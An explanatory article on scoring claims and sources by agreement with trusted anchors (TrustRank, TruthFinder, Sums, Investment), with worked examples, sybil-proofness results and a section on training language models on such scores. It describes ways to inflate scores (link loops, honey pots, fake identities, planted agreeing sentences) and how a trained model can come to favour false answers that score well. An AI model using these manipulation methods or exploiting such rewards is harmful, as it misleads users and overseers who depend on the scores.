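# Scoring claims by agreement with trusted sources, and what goes wrong when AI is trained on the scores

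## How agreement with trusted sources becomes a truth score

A consensus-propagation score estimates how likely a statement is to be true, or how far a source deserves trust, based on which statements and sources agree with each other. A computer starts from a few items that someone already trusts and gives everything else a provisional score. It then repeatedly averages each score with the scores of the items that agree or disagree with it, until the scores stop changing. In 2004 researchers used an early version to separate honest websites from spam. Later versions scored facts in databases and documents for language models (the systems behind chatbots), and by 2026 developers were using related scores to train the models themselves.

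Sources disagree, and nobody has time to check them. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) uses the height of Mount Everest as an example. Google's top results gave 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. A simple count picks 29,035, the most common figure, but the survey takes Wikipedia's 29,029 as the truth. Counting fails here because it treats every source as equally reliable. A better method would give reliable sources more weight, but nobody knows in advance which sources are reliable, so the algorithm has to infer reliability from the same pattern of agreement it is evaluating.

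### Claims, sources and anchors

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, such as a person's date of birth. A source is anything that asserts claims, such as a website, document, human rater or model. Together they form a graph, with a dot for each claim or source and a line between any two that are related. One claim supports another if its truth makes the other more likely, and contradicts it if the two cannot both be true. Lines usually have weights, often the confidence of the program that compared the two texts.

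In *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, Singleton and Booth (2022) show how the graph can break a tie that a plain count cannot. Two workers give different labels to a picture. On a second picture, two more workers agree with one of them, and nobody agrees with the other. An algorithm that scores workers as well as labels then breaks the tie on the first picture in favour of the worker the others agreed with. This is sensible if the two additional workers judged the second picture for themselves.

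An anchor is a source or claim whose score comes from outside the graph, because someone trusts it or has checked it. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li and Chen (2026) describe a system that scores the documents a language model reads before answering. They explain that it needs anchors because the links between documents show whether they agree or conflict, but not whether they are reliable. Users provide the anchors by judging the model's answers, and the system traces those judgments back to the documents behind the answers. The analysis assumes at least one anchor in every connected part of the graph. Without one, two documents that support each other and link to nothing else would satisfy the equations equally well with both scores at 1, both at 0, or both at any value in between.

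### The update

Most of these systems use some variant of one rule:

new score = (1 − damping) × starting value + damping × weighted average of neighbours

The damping factor is the share of a document's score that comes from its neighbours in each round. *ClaimTrust* (Qian, Li and Wang, 2025), for instance, sets it at 0.85 and starts ordinary documents at 0.5 and trusted ones at 1. In the simplest treatment, a supporting neighbour contributes its own score to a weighted average, and a contradicting neighbour contributes one minus its score. Li and Chen's method penalises the squared difference between the scores of two supporting documents, and the squared difference between 1 and the sum of two contradicting documents' scores. If a document has no user feedback and its neighbours' scores are held fixed, the score that minimises the penalty is the same weighted average.

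Suppose an archive holds four claims about a doctor named Hall.

- A: Hall was born in 1900. Someone has checked this against a register, so A is the anchor and stays at 1.
- B: Hall entered medical school in 1920, aged 20. B and A support each other.
- C: Hall qualified in 1925, after five years of study. C and B support each other.
- D: Hall qualified in 1931. D and C contradict each other.

B, C and D start at 0.5, all lines have equal weight, and the damping factor is 0.8. In the first round, B becomes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (1 + 0.5)/2, which is 0.70. C and D do not change yet, because their neighbours were at 0.5 when the round began.

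| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Fixed point | 1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The anchor's influence travels one line per round and weakens as it goes. It reaches B first, then C, and in the third round it lowers D's score, because D contradicts a claim whose score has risen. The last row shows the fixed point, the set of scores that another round leaves unchanged. The method converges if its scores approach such a point, and Yin and Tan proved in 2011 that their version does.

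But the arithmetic converges whether or not A is true. If the clerk who kept the register wrote down the wrong year, every number in the table would still be the same.

### Why agreement is evidence at all

Suppose two sources answer a question with ten possible answers, one of them correct. Each source is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. Both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but they give the same wrong answer in only one ninth of those cases. So if the two agree, their answer is right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04/9), or about 0.993, compared with 0.8 for either source alone.

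The philosopher C. I. Lewis made the same point in 1946 about witnesses who are individually unreliable but independently tell the same story. A witness could tell many different false stories, so two witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes this case.

If the second source copied the first, their agreement was certain from the start, and the answer is right with probability 0.80, just as it was with one source. The graph looks the same as it would if the sources were independent. Sources are dependent when their agreement has a common cause, and such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This is a practical problem because websites copy one another constantly.

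Independent sources also have to do better than chance for their agreement to count as evidence. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects and twenty witnesses who all name Smith without having conferred. If each witness's word, taken alone, leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 0.1, then all twenty together leave it at 0.1. On the assumptions Roche sets out, a witness whose word alone doesn't change the probability must be nine times as likely to be a habitual liar as a habitual truth-teller. This cancels the support the agreement would seem to give, even though twenty strangers would hardly pick the same name by luck. The two-source formula also gives 0.1 when sources that are each right 10% of the time agree, since 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81/9) = 0.1.

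Agreement between sources can be evidence for an answer even when the sources are quite inaccurate, as long as they do better than chance. If two independent sources are each right only 20% of the time and their errors are evenly scattered, an answer they share is right 36% of the time. If each is right only 5% of the time, their agreement is evidence against the answer, and its probability falls to about 2%.

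The best-known theorem in this area concerns yes-or-no questions, where a random guess is right half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the version that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are right independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is wrong about 98% of the time.

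Voters' errors can be correlated even when ballots are secret, which violates the independence that Condorcet assumed. Voters who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading document or learned the same bad method. Holding these common causes fixed may restore independence, but some of them are misleading evidence, and given misleading evidence most voters are more likely to be wrong than right. The encyclopedia's entry treats this as a basic tension between assuming that voters are independent and assuming that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and it rejects the conclusion that very large groups are infallible.

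### How independent are language models?

Language models' answers have many causes in common, beginning with the text the models learn from. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

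Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) give a formula for this loss in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide roughly as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The researchers asked five small open models which of two responses is better, with two prompt styles per model, making ten judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted for about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from three different companies, each 91–93% accurate, had an average error correlation of 0.56 and counted for 1.4.

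We can use these figures in the earlier calculation with ten possible answers. If two sources have the same 80% accuracy, an error correlation of 0.56, and an 87% chance of choosing the same wrong answer when both are wrong, their agreement is right with probability 0.866 instead of 0.993. Most of the improvement expected from the second source is lost, although this is only an illustration because the figures come from different tests.

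Still, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement across different models can pick out correct reasoning better than process reward models, which are trained specifically to grade reasoning step by step. This works when the models converge on the correct answer but give different wrong answers. The paper also defines a floor, the share of problems on which every model gives the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these errors, because they look the same as unanimous correct answers.

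### Averaging until everyone agrees

In repeated averaging, each member of a group gives every member a weight, themselves included, with the weights adding up to one. Everyone then replaces their estimate with the weighted average of the group's estimates, and repeats this until nobody's estimate changes. John French used the method in 1956 to describe power within groups, Morris DeGroot turned it into a general model of consensus in 1974, and Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner argued in 1981 that it was a rational way to settle a disagreement.

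*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) gives an example of three people who repeatedly update their opinions by listening to each other. The first splits their attention equally between the other two, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. They always settle on a weighted average of their starting opinions, with weights of two fifths for each of the first two people and one fifth for the third. If they start with guesses of 10, 20 and 60, they settle on 24, whatever the true value is.

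Golub and Jackson assume that each person in the group starts with the true value plus an independent error that averages to zero. As the group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. A small set of people to whom everyone pays attention is enough to prevent this. How quickly the group reaches agreement has no bearing on whether the agreement is correct.

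Anchored scoring deliberately breaks that condition. An anchor is a member with outsized influence. The designer gives up the averaging of errors and bets that the anchor's accuracy will make up for the loss, which is reasonable if the anchor is good.

Lehrer and Wagner had no anchors to appeal to and defended the procedure itself. They argued that refusing to average amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatism. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, reply that this argument applies only to people who have already accepted the model. They see a case for moving towards a respected colleague once, but the second round adds only the information that colleagues have moved, so repeating the step counts the same evidence twice. Repeated averaging also favours stubborn people. If one of two people keeps 90% of the weight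 for themselves while the other splits the weight evenly, the stubborn one ends up with five sixths of the influence. Martini and colleagues conclude that the method suits questions of taste or priority, where a group may want agreement for its own sake, much better than questions of fact, where reaching consensus and reaching the truth are different goals.

Their objection also applies to the generic update, even though the starting values there preserve some disagreement. In the Hall example, B gets a score of 0.70 from the anchor in the first round. Its later rise to 0.76 comes only from its own earlier increase, which raised C's score and so raised B's again.

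### When a score becomes a reward

Scores of this kind fail in four recurring ways. They can settle on a stable but wrong answer. In circular support, claims or sources raise each other's scores with no independent evidence for any of them. In majority entrenchment, repeated scoring or training strengthens the most common answer until a correct minority answer cannot recover. In anchor poisoning, false material gets into the trusted set, or trusted sources endorse it.

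How much this matters depends on how people use the score. In a ranking, only the order matters. Singleton and Booth discard the numbers for most of their analysis because, they argue, existing algorithms' scores may have no meaning of their own. Li and Chen's system combines each document's trust score with its relevance to the question and passes the top five documents to a language model. A bad score lets a bad document through, though it may not affect the model's answer.

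The number must meet a higher standard in evaluation, because conclusions depend on its size. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 100 comparisons from one category of a standard test and checked whether their ten judges preferred one set of responses to another. When they counted every judge's vote as separate evidence, 79% of the panels showed a statistically significant difference. When they treated each comparison as one observation, regardless of the number of judges, only 52% did. Someone relying on the first method would have declared many winners that the evidence did not support.

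A reward is the number that training pushes a model to increase. The model produces many answers, the scoring system grades them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a false answer scores well for some accidental reason, the model will tend to come across it during training and produce it more often, even if nobody intends to cheat.

A few new claims can shift the scores in the archive. Suppose C is right and D is wrong, and something now benefits when D's score rises. Ten new claims that restate D and link only to D raise its score from 0.38 to 0.48 and lower C's from 0.65 to 0.60. With a starting value of 0.5, this circular support can bring D's score close to 0.5 but never above it.

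An easier trick has a larger effect. Suppose the four letters stand for whole web pages, and page D adds one true sentence, that Hall was born in 1900. D now agrees with the anchor while still contradicting C. Although the register is still correct and the formula has not changed, D's score rises to 0.70 and C's falls to 0.50, so the page with the wrong date outranks the page with the right one.

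One of Singleton and Booth's simplifying assumptions is that sources do not copy one another or try to improve their own standing. This may be nearly true of a closed archive. It stopped being true of the web once a high search position brought in visitors and money, because ranking then rewarded the pages' owners. The assumption fails entirely when a model is trained on the score. If the score comes from the model's own answers, the model is also both a source and the thing being scored. Suppose 60% of its answers to a question share the same mistake. A single vote returns that mistake once, but training on the vote makes the mistake more common, so the next vote starts from a larger majority.

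## TrustRank: spreading trust from hand-checked websites

Search engines in the early 2000s ranked pages partly by the links pointing to them, so a spammer who wanted visitors for a page might build thousands of bogus pages linking to it. Search companies employed staff to find and remove such pages, which was slow and expensive. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed that an expert check a small number of websites by hand and an algorithm extend those verdicts to the rest of the web by following links.

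The approved sites are the anchors, which the paper calls seeds. TrustRank scores sources, and a source counts as good if it isn't trying to deceive search engines, so a good source can still give the wrong birth year for Dr Hall.

### How the algorithm works

TrustRank is a small change to PageRank, the score that Google's founders introduced in 1998. PageRank treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, explain it with an imaginary surfer who follows random links forever, but at each step has a small chance, typically 15%, of jumping to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the fraction of time the surfer spends there. In TrustRank the surfer jumps only to seeds. The update becomes:

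new score = 0.15 × starting value + 0.85 × sum of the shares received from linking pages

The seeds start with equal scores that add up to 1, and every other page starts at 0. Each page splits its score equally among the pages it links to, so a page with three links gives a third to each. Gyöngyi and colleagues reason that people choose links less carefully when they add hundreds of them. They used the usual PageRank damping factor of 0.85 and ran 20 rounds.

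The method depends on the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which the paper calls approximate isolation. Someone who writes an honest page has little reason to send readers to spam. But spammers can put links to bad pages on a good site by posting them on an unmoderated message board. They can also build a honey pot, a set of useful pages (copies of Unix documentation, for example) with hidden links to spam. Other people link to the useful pages in good faith, which raises the ranking of the spam. The assumption covers only links from good pages to bad ones, since spam pages often link to good pages.

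Because an expert can check only a few pages, the researchers looked for seeds from which trust could spread along links to many other pages. They reversed every link on the web and ran PageRank on the result, a procedure they call inverse PageRank. They also considered checking the pages with the highest ordinary PageRank, because searchers are most likely to see them. On artificial webs, inverse PageRank did slightly better.

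### A web of seven pages

The paper illustrates the method with four good pages and three spam pages. The expert has time to check three pages, and inverse PageRank selects pages 2, 4 and 5. The expert approves 2 and 4 and rejects 5.

| Page | Type | Links to | Starting value | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | good, seed | 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | good | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
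| 4 | good, seed | 5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | spam | 6, 7 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 6 | spam | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 7 | spam | none | 0 | 0.05 |

These scores are not probabilities, since even an approved page gets only 0.18. Ideally, 70 of every 100 pages with a score of 0.7 would be good, but Gyöngyi and colleagues consider that very hard to achieve. They aim only to give higher scores to pages that are more likely to be good.

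Page 1 is good but scores 0 because no page links to it. Page 5 is spam but scores 0.13, slightly more than the good page 3, because page 4 links to it by mistake. Page 4 has no other links, so page 5 receives all the trust that page 4 passes on. The expert had already checked page 5 and recognised it as spam, but the formula doesn't use that verdict. A rejected candidate starts at 0 like any unchecked page, and trust from other pages can still raise its score.

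In TrustRank, trust fades with distance from the good seeds. In a cruder version, the researchers gave full trust to every page within a fixed number of links of a good seed. Starting from pages 1 and 3, a limit of two links covers all four good pages and no spam, but a limit of three also gives page 5, a spam page, the same full score as the pages the expert approved.

Page 2 scores higher than page 4, although both are seeds. The paper treats this as further evidence that page 2 is good, since the high-scoring page 3 links to it. But if we remove the mistaken link from page 4 to page 5 and recalculate, the order reverses, with page 4 at 0.125 and page 2 at 0.117. Page 2 scored higher because trust leaked from page 4 into the spam pages, and one of those, page 6, links to page 3, which links to page 2. The rest of the trust page 2 gets from page 3 is its own trust coming back, a small example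 of circular support.

### The AltaVista test

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on all the pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They grouped these several billion pages into about 31 million sites and ranked the sites by inverse PageRank. They kept the roughly 7,900 of the top 25,000 sites that appeared in a major web directory, then checked the first 1,250 by hand and accepted 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be run by an identifiable authority, such as a government body, a university or a company, because the quality of such sites was less likely to decline soon.

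To evaluate the scores, the researchers divided the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, each holding 5% of the total PageRank. The top group contained 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. They inspected 50 sites from each group, 1,000 in all, and discarded 252 that were dead, empty, duplicates of other sites or too hard to classify. Of the remaining 748, 135 were spam. They then sorted all the sites by TrustRank into 20 groups of the same sizes as before.

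The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam. Under PageRank, nearly 20% of the usable sample sites in the second group were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. On average, TrustRank moved spam sites from the second PageRank group down seven groups.

The advantage is much smaller further down the ranking. In the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the sample sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those groups held only 55% of the good sites. TrustRank could not distinguish among the 13 million sites that had no incoming links, because all of them scored 0. The researchers did not think this mattered much, because such sites appear low in search results.

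The comparison near the top is convincing about the direction of the difference, but it is based on few sites. With 50 sites drawn from each group, the 20% in the second PageRank group amounts to at most ten sites.

The labelling is a bigger concern. The researchers could not find a search-company expert with time for the work, so Gyöngyi watched such experts identify spam and then spent weeks applying their methods. Gyöngyi both approved the seeds and graded the sample, so any peculiarity in his idea of spam would affect both and make the algorithm look more accurate. Sites also needed to have few or no links to spam to be labelled reputable, which made approximate isolation partly true by definition in the test.

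The date of the crawl also favoured TrustRank. By August 2003, spammers had spent years trying to raise their link-based rankings, but TrustRank was still unpublished, so nobody had tried to beat it.

### Weak points in the seeds

Spammers were already getting onto the list of candidate seeds without trying to. The sites with the highest inverse PageRank were disproportionately spam because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites edited by volunteers. A copy has the same links to good sites as the original, so it looks like an excellent place for trust to start. Anyone can add outgoing links to their own site, so a rule that favors sites with such links is easy to satisfy. The researchers removed the copies by requiring seeds to be listed in a major directory, which made the seed list depend on the directories' editors as well as the researchers'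 own judgment.

Honey pots are harder to deal with. A careful expert may approve a university site that links to useful documentation, and both the expert and the university have acted reasonably. But if the documentation contains hidden links to spam, trust still passes through it to the spam.

A list of 178 seeds is short enough to check by hand, but it cannot represent every subject on the web. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison (2006) instead took seeds from web directories, using 20,005 in their main experiment. Of these, 95 were on a list of known spam sites. Directory editors can miss spam or accept a page for its content despite the spam, and a spammer can take over an expired web address that is still listed.

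Their main complaint, though, is that TrustRank favors topics with more seeds. If we sort the seeds by topic and run TrustRank separately for each topic, the overall TrustRank score is the average of the separate scores, weighted by the number of seeds in each topic. If there are more seeds about sport than about image processing, a page linked from sports sites has an advantage over an equally good page linked from image-processing sites. Popular topics also attract more spammers, so the bias helps pages in the topics where spam is most common.

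Wu and colleagues give an example with eight pages, in which one topic has one seed and another has two. Page 3 is one link away from the single seed and scores 0.060. Page 6 is two links from any seed but scores 0.085, because it gets most of its trust from the topic with two seeds. If page 6 were spam, it would still outrank page 3. They correct this by scoring each topic separately and adding the scores with equal weight, which gives page 3 a score of 0.173 and page 6 a score of 0.152.

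They tested this on about 350,000 Swiss sites. A Swiss search company supplied the data along with its own list of 3,589 spam sites, so the researchers were not grading their own labels. They counted how many of the listed sites appeared in the top ten of 20 groups:

| Method | Spam sites in the top ten groups |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with all refinements | 33 |

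The refined version used 326 narrower topics, dropped the lower-scoring half of the seeds in each, and gave more weight to seeds and topics with high PageRank. Grouping seeds by topic seems to matter. When the researchers instead split the seeds at random ten times, into sets of the same sizes, they found between 46 and 74 spam sites in the top groups. Every random split did worse than the split by topic, and three did worse than plain TrustRank.

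Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weighting topics equally lowers spam in large communities but raises it in small ones, because a small topic's few seeds now count for as much as a large topic's many. A spammer who noticed this would look for a topic with only a handful of seeds.

TrustRank also demotes honest pages. In a separate crawl of 65 million pages, the researchers checked a random sample of 148 pages that TrustRank had placed in a lower group than PageRank had, and identified only 30 as spam. With the topical version, 50 of 164 were spam. Even with 194,000 seeds, about 80% of the pages in that crawl received no trust. A low TrustRank score is poor evidence that a page is bad, because it often means only that the page is far from the seeds.

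### Fake identities

A spammer with one website can easily create a thousand more. Computer scientists call such fake identities sybils. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, worked out which kinds of scoring schemes can withstand them.

They consider a network whose members give one another trust through links, and a function that turns the links into scores. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), summarise the rules of the attack. An attacker may create extra nodes and divide the trust they already receive among them in any way, but the total trust from honest members stays the same. The attacker may also link their own nodes to one another in any way.

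Three definitions are needed for the result:

- A scheme is *symmetric* if scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the nodes changes nothing. PageRank is symmetric. TrustRank is not, because it matters which nodes are seeds.
- A scheme is *value-sybilproof* if none of the attacker's identities can end up with a higher score than the attacker had before the attack.
- A scheme is *rank-sybilproof* if none of those identities can catch up with a member who used to rank above the attacker.

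The theorem is that no symmetric scheme is rank-sybilproof unless it gives everyone the same score. Suppose Ann ranks below Bob. She builds a copy of the network out of fake identities, with one fake for each member, including Bob, and one fake link for each real link. A symmetric scheme's scores depend only on the pattern of links, and the two halves have the same pattern, so the fake Bob must get the same score as the real one. Ann then controls an identity that ranks level with Bob.

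According to Loiseau, the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one node rather than copy the entire network. A single node can be very effective against PageRank. Suppose a page receives a score of x from elsewhere and links only to a fake page, which links straight back. Each trip around this loop returns 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of the page's score. Its total is therefore x/(1 − 0.7225), or about 3.6x. Hopcroft and Sheldon likewise report that this trick can often multiply a page's PageRank by three or four.

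Seeds defeat the copying attack. Ann's copy contains no seeds, so the surfer never jumps into it. If no trusted page links to it either, every page in it scores 0, no matter how many fake pages it contains.

But TrustRank is still vulnerable once some trust reaches a bad page, because the loop multiplies it, as it does in PageRank. In the seven-page example, suppose the owner of page 5 replaces its links to pages 6 and 7 with one link to a new fake page that links back. Page 5's score rises from 0.13 to 0.38, three times the score of the highest-scoring good page. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) describe the same two-node loop as a successful attack on personalised PageRank, the family of methods that includes TrustRank.

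Hopcroft and Sheldon close this loophole by scoring each page on the probability that the surfer reaches it before the next jump. A page's outgoing links affect only where the surfer goes after reaching it, so they can't raise the page's own score. If every jump also goes to a fixed set of trusted pages, an attacker gains nothing by creating fake pages.

By this measure, page 5 scores 0.71 with or without the loop. That is still higher than the 0.63 that page 2, a seed, scores in the original seven-page web. The change removes the benefit of fake pages but does not correct for the mistaken link from page 4.

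Other schemes that start from a trusted node can also resist fakes. Maximum flow treats links as pipes and scores each member by how much trust can flow to them from the trusted node. Trust can reach a fake only through the links that honest members gave the attacker, so no fake can receive more than the attacker could. Loiseau lists this scheme as value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof. An attacker cannot gain flow, but may be able to overtake another member by cutting off flow that used to reach that member through the attacker. PathRank, which scores members by their shortest path from the trusted node, is both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof. Any member whose shortest path runs through the attacker was already further from the trusted node than the attacker, and so already ranked lower.

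Researchers disagree about whether these definitions are too strict or too weak. Hopcroft and Sheldon call Cheng and Friedman's standard very strong because it forbids any improvement in rank, and they prefer to limit the damage an attacker can do. Stannat and colleagues consider it too weak because it applies to each of the attacker's identities separately. Under maximum flow, a hundred fakes can each have nearly the same score as the attacker. In a file-sharing network where members send files to those with good scores, the attacker could then collect a hundred times as much, although no single identity has gained anything.

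## TruthFinder and its successors: scoring without anchors

TrustRank starts from websites that an expert has approved. Truth discovery, a family of methods from database research, is designed to work without that check. It compares sources that answer the same questions, such as who wrote a book or when a flight leaves. The algorithm usually gives every source the same trust score at first and uses these scores to compute a confidence for each claim. It then recomputes each source's trust from the confidence of its claims, and repeats both steps until the scores settle.

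In their survey, Li and colleagues illustrate the aim of truth discovery with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. For Barack Obama, two sources give Kenya and Source 2 gives Hawaii. A majority vote picks Kenya. According to the survey, truth discovery can infer that Source 2 is more reliable and therefore pick Hawaii.

But the answers alone don't show that Source 2 is more reliable. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other on three politicians, and each agrees with Source 1 on one other: Source 2 about George Washington (Virginia) and Source 3 about Obama (Kenya). All three sources disagree about Gandhi. A method that uses only the pattern of agreement therefore has no basis for preferring Source 2. If it breaks the tie on Gandhi at random, it may favour Source 2 and conclude that Obama was born in Hawaii, but it is just as likely to favour Source 3 and conclude that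 Washington was born in Maryland. Looking up where Gandhi was born would break the tie properly, but that claim would then be an anchor.

### How TruthFinder works

Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu introduced TruthFinder in 2007. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, set out its equations, which in words are:

raw score of a claim = sum of −ln(1 − trust) over the sources that make it

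adjusted score = raw score + ρ × sum of (similarity × raw score) over the other answers to the same question

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−γ × adjusted score))

trust of a source = average confidence of its claims

The chance that independent sources are all wrong is the product of their separate chances of error. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum and avoids numbers too small for a computer to store.

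The second line lets an answer gain support from similar answers. If one bookshop lists two authors for a book and another lists the same two plus a third, the shorter list lends some support to the longer one, but not vice versa. The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much this support counts.

The third line is a logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Without it, five sources with a trust of 0.8 would give a claim a confidence of 0.9997, which is far too high if some of them copied. Yin, Han and Yu therefore multiply the score by a small constant, γ, to allow for dependence between sources. Their "dampening factor", unlike the damping factor in the earlier sections, does not tie scores to their starting values. Waguih and Berti-Équille varied the starting trust from 0 to 0.99 on one dataset and saw no significant change in the results.

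Suppose two websites give 1931 as the year Dr Hall qualified and a third gives the correct year, 1925. All three start with a trust of 0.8, γ is 0.3, and the two dates don't count as similar. The raw scores are 3.22 for 1931 and 1.61 for 1925, which give confidences of 0.72 and 0.62. If the websites make no other claims, these confidences become their new trust values, which settle at 0.65 and 0.56 after further rounds.

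The wrong date scores slightly higher than the right one. Both dates have a confidence above 0.5, although they can't both be right. This is because a claim's raw score depends only on the sources that make it, so sources that give a different answer don't lower it. Without the similarity step, TruthFinder can't give any claim a confidence below 0.5.

### The bookshop test

Yin, Han and Yu tested TruthFinder on listings for 1,263 computer-science books from 877 bookshops on AbeBooks, an online marketplace. The bookshops often disagreed about who wrote a book. The researchers checked TruthFinder's results for 100 randomly chosen books against the names on the covers. It identified the right authors for 85 of them, ignoring the order of names.

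*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) repeated the test with duplicates removed and the order of authors counted. TruthFinder was right on 83% of the books and a majority vote on 71%. Without its similarity step, TruthFinder also fell to 71%, so on these books, estimating how far to trust each shop improved on voting only when the algorithm also compared the author lists.

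This may be because bookshops tend to leave authors out. Missing authors were by far the most common error in the majority vote, affecting 23 books, and the similarity step favours longer lists. Waguih and Berti-Équille's figures for the same data fit this explanation. For both methods, 98% of the accepted claims were correct, but TruthFinder found 92% of the true claims, while voting found only 80%.

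The trust values were much too high. Dong and colleagues checked 46 shops that each listed more than ten of the 100 books. The shops were right 54% of the time on average, but TruthFinder without similarity estimated their accuracy at 91%. Anyone who used these values to decide which shops were good enough would have approved many bad ones.

### Sums, Investment and the shrinking minority

Sums, which Jeff Pasternack and Dan Roth published in 2010, is simpler. A source's trust is the sum of its claims' scores, and a claim's score is the sum of its sources' trust. After each round, the algorithm divides all trust values by the largest trust value and all claim scores by the largest claim score, so the numbers don't grow without limit.

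Suppose three sources, A, B and C, answer N questions. A and B copy the same wrong answers from somewhere, and C answers every question correctly. A and B each have trust a, and C has trust c.

- Each false claim scores a + a = 2a.
- Each true claim scores c.
- The new trust of A and of B is N × 2a.
- The new trust of C is N × c.

Each round halves C's trust relative to a copier's, from c/a to c/(2a). If all three start at 1, C's trust is 1/2 after the first normalised round, 1/4 after the second and 1/1024 after the tenth. The number of questions cancels out, so collecting more data doesn't help.

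This is majority entrenchment, and a related process can occur when developers train a language model on its own most common answers. A plain vote would also get these questions wrong, by two votes to one, but it would treat each question separately. Under Sums, the errors on these questions affect the scores on others. If only A and C answer another question, a vote would be tied, but Sums would score A's answer overwhelmingly higher.

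The same arithmetic can also favour the truth. If three accurate sources oppose two copiers, the copiers' trust relative to the accurate sources falls by a third in every round. Sums magnifies any lead, and its final scores look equally decisive whichever side was right.

In Investment, also by Pasternack and Roth, each source divides its trust equally among its claims. A claim's score is the total trust invested in it, raised to the power 1.2, and each investor gets back a share in proportion to its stake. If two sources each invest one unit in the same claim, it scores 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so each gets back about 15% more than it would alone. With the same three sources, C's relative trust after k rounds is 2^(1 − 1.2^k). It falls more slowly than under Sums at first, to about 1/37 after ten rounds, but the decline accelerates, and from the sixteenth round C's relative trust is lower than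 under Sums.

### Requirements that conflict

Singleton and Booth study truth discovery the way theorists study voting rules. They list properties that a method might have, called axioms, and work out which are compatible.

| Axiom | What it requires | Voting | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Better claims make a source rank higher, and better sources make a claim rank higher | no | yes |
| Symmetry | Names make no difference | yes | yes |
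| Unanimity | No claim outranks one that every source makes | yes | yes |
| Groundedness | No claim ranks below one that no source makes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | A new supporter improves a claim's rank, or at least breaks its ties | yes | no |
| Per-object independence | The ranking of answers to one question ignores claims about other questions | yes | no |
| Strong independence | The ranking of two claims depends only on which sources make them | yes | no |
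| Per-component independence | Parts of the graph with no path between them don't affect each other's rankings | yes | no |

No method can satisfy Coherence, Symmetry, Monotonicity and per-object independence together. The proof uses the two pictures from the first section, where two workers disagree about the first picture and two more workers side with one of them on the second. If each picture is scored independently, Symmetry requires the two labels on the first picture to tie, and Monotonicity ranks the more popular label higher on the second. The worker who chose the popular label then has the better set of claims, so Coherence ranks that worker higher. Coherence must then also rank that worker's label higher on the first picture, which contradicts the tie.

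Singleton and Booth resolve the conflict by giving up per-object independence. They reject both this axiom and strong independence because the point of truth discovery is to take a source's record on other questions into account.

They do object to Sums failing Monotonicity and per-component independence. Suppose a group of sources all make the same claims, and no other source makes them. If every other source makes at most half as many claims, and every other claim has at most half as many supporters, all scores outside the group shrink towards zero at least as fast as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. The group doesn't have to contradict any other source, so a set of identical football websites could reduce the score of every medical claim in the same database to zero. Once two medical claims both score zero, a new supporter for one of them can't break the tie.

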